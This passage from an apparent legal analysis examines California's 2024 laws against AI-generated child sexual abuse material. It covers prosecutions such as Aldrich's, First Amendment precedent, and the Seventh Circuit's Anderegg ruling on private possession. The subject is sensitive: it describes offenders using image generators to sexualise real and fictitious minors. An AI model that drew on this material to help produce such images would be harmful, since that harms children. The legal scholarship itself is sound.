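The prosecution of Dayton Aldrich, a community development specialist for the City of Santa Barbara, is more informative. It also began with a tip from NCMEC, but this one was about a conversation in which an account based in Santa Barbara discussed the sexual molestation of high school students with a user in North Carolina. Police traced the account's internet address to Aldrich's apartment and reviewed his chats on Kik, a messaging app. The lead investigator, Eric Davis, recognized him in selfies in the chats because Aldrich had once worked for the county district attorney as a victim program assistant. Police arrested him in August 2025.

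In the arrest affidavit, quoted by the Santa Barbara Independent, Davis wrote that Aldrich had created and shared several images of CSAM. Davis identified two of the people depicted, a former child actress and a teenager with a following on TikTok, and confirmed that both were minors in the photographs Aldrich had used to make AI-generated pornography. Aldrich, who had no criminal record, initially faced several felony charges and pleaded guilty to one count of possessing CSAM. The court sentenced him to a year in county jail and two years of probation, and he must register as a sex offender for life.

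These were morphed images of real children, broadly the kind that the court in *Gerber* had held Californians could lawfully possess. If AI supplied the bodies, prosecutors would have struggled to bring a possession charge over them in 2024. The newspaper credits AB 1831 with the conviction, which is plausible, but it does not say which paragraph of section 311.11 Aldrich admitted violating. Paragraph (a)(2) covers the pictures if they were obscene; otherwise the prosecution would have needed to use (a)(1) and overcome *Gerber*. The count may also rest on other images, since Davis identified only two of the victims. Because Aldrich pleaded guilty, no judge or jury had to decide whether any of the images were obscene or which paragraph applied.

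A case in Napa County may test the obscenity offense more directly. The available account, Hoodline's *AI Child Sex-Image Warrants Rock Napa County, Investigators Say* (2026), is an AI-assisted summary of reporting by the Napa Valley Register, so its details deserve some caution. After a tip from the FBI, deputies searched a home in American Canyon on 20 November 2025 and seized two phones. They said that one held several hundred AI-generated pornographic images, many of which seemed to show people under 18. They reported finding a note on the other phone with wording for prompts, the written instructions given to an image generator. The county court issued a warrant for the man's arrest on a felony possession charge, but officers had not yet carried it out as of 10 March 2026. Police arrested a second man in the same investigation, who allegedly had about 20 explicit images of children.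 Hoodline does not describe those images as AI-generated.

Hoodline mentions no identified child in the American Canyon images. If they are wholly synthetic, prosecutors cannot charge the real-child offense and must prove obscenity. The note could help prove the other elements. A person who asks a generator for a young subject will find it hard to deny knowing that the result appears to show one. But a charge of privately possessing such images is the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge, and a federal judge dismissed one in *United States v. Anderegg*.

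The man is also accused of creating obscene matter with AI. Neither law punishes private creation by itself, so prosecutors would presumably have to show that he meant to distribute, exhibit or exchange the images.

In Ventura County, where the campaign for the law began, a man appeared in court in October 2026 on two felony counts of possessing CSAM created with AI, according to the television station KEYT (Gillies, 2026). The charges have not gone to trial. "Created with AI" could mean a real child's face on a generated body or a child who never existed, so the description fits either possession offense. Prosecutors may have filed two counts because they allege possession on two dates or in two places, or because they charged the two offenses as alternatives.

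Everyone accused in these cases is an adult. NCMEC says it is also tracking cases across the country in which classmates use "nudify" apps to make and spread fake nudes of each other. Such cases would be harder to follow in California, even if prosecutors brought many, because juvenile courts generally keep their records confidential.

### Counting the cases

News reports are a poor guide to how often prosecutors use the law. Bell was famous and Aldrich worked for the city, but less notable defendants may get no coverage. Wahab's failed bill, SB 933, would have required the state Department of Justice to collect statistics on AI-related violations. Neither AB 1831 nor SB 1381 includes such a requirement.

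Ordinary conviction records would not identify AI cases unless they were unusually detailed. Both possession offenses are in section 311.11, so a count of convictions under that section would combine AI cases with those involving photographs and videos of real abuse. Counting only convictions under paragraph (a)(2) would help, but that count would miss AI-altered pictures charged under (a)(1) and include obscene drawings and photographs of young-looking adults made without AI.

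## How far does the First Amendment let the law reach?

Whether a conviction under the 2024 laws would survive a First Amendment challenge depends mostly on whether the image shows a real child and whether the defendant shared it. Much of the law on the first question comes from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the 2002 decision that California's drafters had to work around.

### The federal ban that failed

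Before 1996, federal law defined child pornography as images made using actual minors. That year, Congress extended the ban to any picture, including a computer-generated one, that showed or appeared to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult-entertainment industry, challenged the wording as a whole without waiting for a prosecution.

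The Supreme Court agreed with the association. Congress had not limited the ban to obscene material, so the government could not defend it as an obscenity law. The government relied instead on *Ferber*, but that case rested on the harm to children used in production, and no children were used to make these images. The ban also covered a great deal of ordinary art. Reason's *A Constitutionally Dubious California Bill Would Ban Possession of AI-Generated Child Pornography* cites two of the Court's examples, a Renaissance painting of a scene from mythology and a Hollywood film whose adult actors look younger than 18.

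The government had offered other justifications, which a federal appeals court reviewed in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). The government argued that abusers could use virtual images to seduce children, but the Supreme Court answered that the government can't ban speech fit for adults just because children might get hold of it. The government also argued that the images whet pedophiles' appetites, but the Court saw only a "remote connection" between the images and any resulting abuse.

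The government also argued that banning virtual images would help eliminate the market for real ones. The Court found this implausible, since few producers would risk prosecution for abusing children if fictional pictures sold just as well. Finally, the government said that convincing fakes made it hard to prove that any picture showed a real child. The Court replied that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

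The justices did not rule on morphed images because the association had not challenged the separate part of the federal statute that covered them. The Court remarked only that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to those in *Ferber*.

### How the drafters changed section 311.2

When Berman introduced AB 1831, it required the material to be obscene, according to Reason. By June 2024, part of the distribution section no longer did. Under the wording described in the Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis, an AI-generated depiction of an apparent minor only had to lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which is one part of the *Miller* test for obscenity.

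The draft dated 19 June, the day after the Senate Committee on Public Safety's hearing, still had this wording for distribution to adults. For distribution to minors, it did not even require that the material lack serious value. Only the commercial offense required "obscene matter".

ACLU California Action objected that section 311.2 would ban two kinds of protected, non-obscene material. The first was AI-generated material that neither depicted a real child nor was produced from real children's images, and the second was material showing an adult who looked under 18. The ACLU called the bill overbroad, meaning that it would ban a substantial amount of protected speech along with what the state could ban. The committee's analyst concluded only that it was "unclear" whether the section complied with the First Amendment.

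The Ventura County District Attorney replied in a letter that AI-generated images of fictitious children would have to meet the full definition of obscenity in section 311. But the disputed clauses did not use the word "obscene", so the reply did not address the objection. The letter's federal precedents were better support. Part of the PROTECT Act, which Congress passed in 2003, also requires only a lack of serious value, and the letter cited *United States v. Dean* (2011), in which the Eleventh Circuit held that this part was not overbroad.

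California's draft covered more than that federal provision. *Reason* describes the provision as limited to depictions of graphic bestiality, sadistic or masochistic abuse, and sexual intercourse. California's definition of sexual conduct also includes exhibiting the genitals for the viewer's sexual stimulation, so *Dean* would have been only a partial answer.

The Legislature resolved the dispute by amending the bill so that both disputed clauses cover "any obscene matter" containing an altered or AI-generated depiction of an apparent minor, as shown in the enacted text reproduced by AGORA. The change meets both objections the ACLU stated when it opposed the bill "unless amended". It also distinguishes AB 1831 from AB 2839, California's law against deceptive election deepfakes, which a federal judge struck down in 2025 because it targeted protected speech.

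### Distributing synthetic images

With that change, the new distribution offenses rest on settled law. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and the Supreme Court has held that the right to keep it at home does not create a right to sell, import or transport it. Several federal appeals courts have applied the same rule to obscene images of children who do not exist. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in *United States v. Schales* (2008), upholding a ban on producing such images, distributing them or possessing them with intent to distribute. The Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Arthur* (2022) that an obscene image need not depict a real minor.

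Defendants still contest the point. In March 2026, Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court to review their client Eddie Seaton's conviction for possessing a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer with intent to distribute it. They stress that the drawing involved no real or real-looking person. California's distribution clauses apply only to altered or AI-generated depictions, which will usually be more realistic.

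*United States v. Williams* (2008), which the District Attorney also cited, helps California less. After *Free Speech Coalition*, Congress made it a crime to offer or request child pornography, whether or not the material existed. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the First Amendment does not protect offers to engage in illegal transactions. As the Senate Committee on Public Safety explains, the speaker under that law had to believe, or intend the listener to believe, that the material showed real children. Section 311.2 has no such requirement, and it punishes producing and sending material as well as offering it, though prosecutors don't need *Williams* if they can prove the material is obscene.

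### Morphed images

In the rulings the committee collected, federal courts have mostly held that the First Amendment does not protect morphed images. In *United States v. Bach* (2005), the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction over a picture that put a known child's face on the naked body of another, unidentified child. A federal trial court in New York went further in *United States v. Hotaling*, holding that Congress could criminalize morphed images even if nobody had filmed or photographed the identifiable child in sexual conduct. The court reasoned that a picture of a recognizable child still harms that child, and that showing more severe conduct will probably cause greater emotional harm.

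This idea of harm differs from the one in *People v. Gerber*, where the California court asked whether making the picture had involved sexually exploiting a child. *Free Speech Coalition* supports both approaches, since its main reasoning concerns how an image is made and its remark about morphed images concerns the person pictured. The *Gerber* court could decline to follow that remark because it was not part of the holding.

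*Hotaling* seems to have the better account of the injury, at least once someone shares the image. A child whose classmates pass around a convincing fake is harmed by being identifiable in it, however it was made. The argument is weaker for a picture that only its owner has seen, as in *Gerber*.

California trial judges must follow *Gerber* despite the Legislature's finding that morphed images are unprotected. Another panel of the Court of Appeal could disagree with *Gerber*, and the California Supreme Court could overrule it. Until then, the safest charge for a privately held morphed image is the obscenity offense, though even that charge would have to survive a challenge under *Stanley v. Georgia*.

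### Obscene material in the home

In *Stanley* (1969), police found three reels of obscene film in a man's home, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state could regulate obscenity broadly but not its "mere possession by the individual in the privacy of his own home". Georgia had argued that it could protect people's minds from the effects of obscenity, but the justices rejected that aim as a reason to enter someone's house. In a footnote, they left room for bans on possessing other material where a state had compelling reasons.

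The Court found such reasons in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), a case that began when police discovered four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in a man's home. The Court said Ohio was trying to protect the children in such pictures and destroy the market for exploiting them, not to improve the man's thoughts. It added that the pictures were a lasting record of abuse and that there was evidence abusers used them to seduce other children.

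California's obscenity offense, section 311.11(a)(2), covers material that is obscene, as in *Stanley*, and looks like the material in *Osborne*, but there may be no child to protect. *Reason* pointed out the conflict with *Stanley* in Berman's original bill. It also noted that federal defendants charged with possessing obscene cartoons had pleaded guilty, so the courts never had to rule on the question.

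The District Attorney's letter did not address this problem. *Schales*, *Arthur* and *Dean* concern the federal offenses of producing, distributing or receiving obscene images, or possessing them with intent to distribute. None upholds a ban on simply keeping such an image at home.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled on that question in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, with an opinion by Lee (2026). The case began in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent apparently AI-generated CSAM to a minor's account. Investigators traced the sender's account to Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI.

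According to the government, Anderegg wrote prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion on his laptop to produce hundreds of sexual images of young children. The government conceded that the images in the charges neither depicted an actual child nor could be linked to one.

Prosecutors charged him with producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16, and possessing them. Chief Judge James Peterson of the federal trial court in western Wisconsin dismissed only the possession charge. The government appealed.

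The government first tried to distinguish *Stanley* on the ground that the federal possession offense requires a link to interstate commerce. Prosecutors planned to prove that link by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Lee answered that the charge still punished Anderegg for what he kept at home. The film reels in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protects only obscene material showing adults, but the judges held that the decision had depended on where the man kept the films, not what they showed.

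The remaining question was whether the government had a reason as strong as Ohio's in *Osborne*. The government argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children, that the images might normalize abuse, that a ban would shrink the market for real CSAM, and that realistic fakes obstruct prosecutions and waste investigators' time. The Supreme Court had rejected essentially the same arguments in 2002. The Seventh Circuit accepted that better technology might have made some of the dangers worse and admitted to "some misgivings", but it considered itself bound by that decision. It also noted that the government had mostly restated its old arguments when it could have offered new evidence.

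This last step is open to question. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the government was trying to justify a ban on speech that was not obscene, including serious films. Anderegg's images were allegedly obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscene images outside the home. A court could find the same reason too weak to justify banning a film but strong enough to override the privacy of someone holding obscene pictures. The government pointed out that the newer statute was limited to obscenity, but the judges were not persuaded. Their reading of the precedents is more natural, since *Stanley* also concerned obscene material and still required a compelling reason.

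Lee wrote a concurrence, a separate opinion agreeing with the result, which Judge Kolar joined. So two of the three judges said they would welcome guidance from the Supreme Court in an appropriate case. Lee recalled that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in 2002 that if technology ever prevented the government from proving that pictures showed real children, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful speech. Lee also cited NCMEC's complaint that even images of nonexistent children take up investigators' time, and a warning that abusers may disguise real photographs as generated ones.

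The ruling left the production, distribution and transfer charges in place. The government had appealed only the dismissal of the possession charge, so the Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the others were constitutional.

### What the ruling means in California

California's state courts must follow the US Supreme Court on the federal Constitution, but they need not follow lower federal courts such as the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. A California defendant would therefore rely on *Stanley* and *Free Speech Coalition* as binding precedent and cite *Anderegg*, which applies both, as persuasive authority.

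The argument would carry over easily to California's law. Like the federal offense, section 311.11(a)(2) makes it a felony to possess obscene material even if the child depicted doesn't exist. It also lacks the commerce element that the government relied on in *Anderegg*. If police find a wholly synthetic image on a laptop in someone's home and have no evidence that the person meant to share it, the possession charge looks vulnerable.

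California prosecutors also have fewer alternatives than federal prosecutors. Federal law makes it a crime to produce obscene images of minors, and Anderegg still faces that charge. California has no equivalent for images made only for private use. Federal prosecutors can also charge someone with receiving obscene images. The Fourth Circuit upheld that offense in *United States v. Whorley* (2008), a case about 20 anime cartoons, reasoning that Congress was regulating commerce rather than possession. California's 2024 laws contain no comparable offense for someone who downloads a wholly synthetic image for private use.

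Still, a successful defense of this kind would not invalidate the whole paragraph. Anderegg brought an as-applied challenge, which concerns only whether a law is unconstitutional on the facts of one case. Prosecutors could keep using (a)(2) for obscene images that someone possesses at work or elsewhere outside the home. A phone carried everywhere or a folder in cloud storage would be harder to classify, because a rule about film reels in a house offers little guidance on either.

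An obscene morphed image would also be a different case from Anderegg's, in which the government had conceded that no real child appeared in the pictures. Lee described the Supreme Court's separate treatment of morphed images as important. A prosecutor with an identifiable victim could argue that *Osborne* applies because the state is protecting that child, though in California the defense would cite *Gerber* in response.

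A Supreme Court decision would settle the federal question for California too. Soon after the August ruling, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026) predicted that the case would probably reach the Court. In November, Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) that the Court should clarify the law.

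### The Legislature's evidence of harm

California would need to show a compelling reason for applying the law inside the home, and the Legislature tried to supply one in AB 1831's findings. It declared that research links viewing CSAM with a higher risk of physically abusing children, and that for "some higher risk offenders" viewing leads to escalation. It also asserted that these harms exist regardless of how the material is produced.

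The research Lee reviewed in *Anderegg*, quoted in Law.co's copy of the opinion, gives mixed support to the claim that viewing child pornography leads to sex offenses. The US Sentencing Commission found in 2021 that 43.9% of federal offenders convicted of possessing child pornography had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or at the same time as the offense. That figure is high, but it covers only people who were caught, and it cannot show that viewing came first. In 2012, the commission reported that most research did not find that viewing causes sex offenses without other risk factors. A 2009 study by Kevin Williams and colleagues left open whether fantasies encourage the behavior, replay past acts, or share a cause with it, such as a strong sex drive.

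The Legislature's claim of a correlation is therefore plausible, and its claim about higher-risk offenders is compatible with the commission's 2012 statement. But the Legislature also applies both claims to synthetic images, and its findings include no separate evidence for doing so. In 2002, the Supreme Court asked for a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between virtual images and abuse. A correlation drawn largely from other material probably doesn't meet that standard.

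The other finding is that making CSAM with AI is "inherently harmful" because generators have learned from "thousands of depictions of known CSAM victims". There is good evidence that training data has included abuse images. Berman cited the Stanford study, and Lee's concurrence quotes a law review article that reports hundreds of CSAM images in one major dataset. Either source is enough to show that the problem was real, but not that every generator learned from such images. The harm depends on what a developer used to train a particular model, so "inherently" is too strong.

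This finding does raise an issue the Supreme Court did not consider in 2002. Lee suggested that a market for AI-generated CSAM might increase demand for real abuse images to train the models, which would raise the concern about markets in *Osborne*. The government had not made this argument, and Lee thought the record contained too little evidence to assess it.

To persuade a court, a prosecutor would have to show more than that a model's training data contained abuse images. The developer may have collected them by accident along with millions of other pictures. In that case, demand for the model's output gave nobody a reason to produce more abuse images. The argument would be stronger against someone who possessed output from a model that its maker had deliberately tuned on pictures of known victims.
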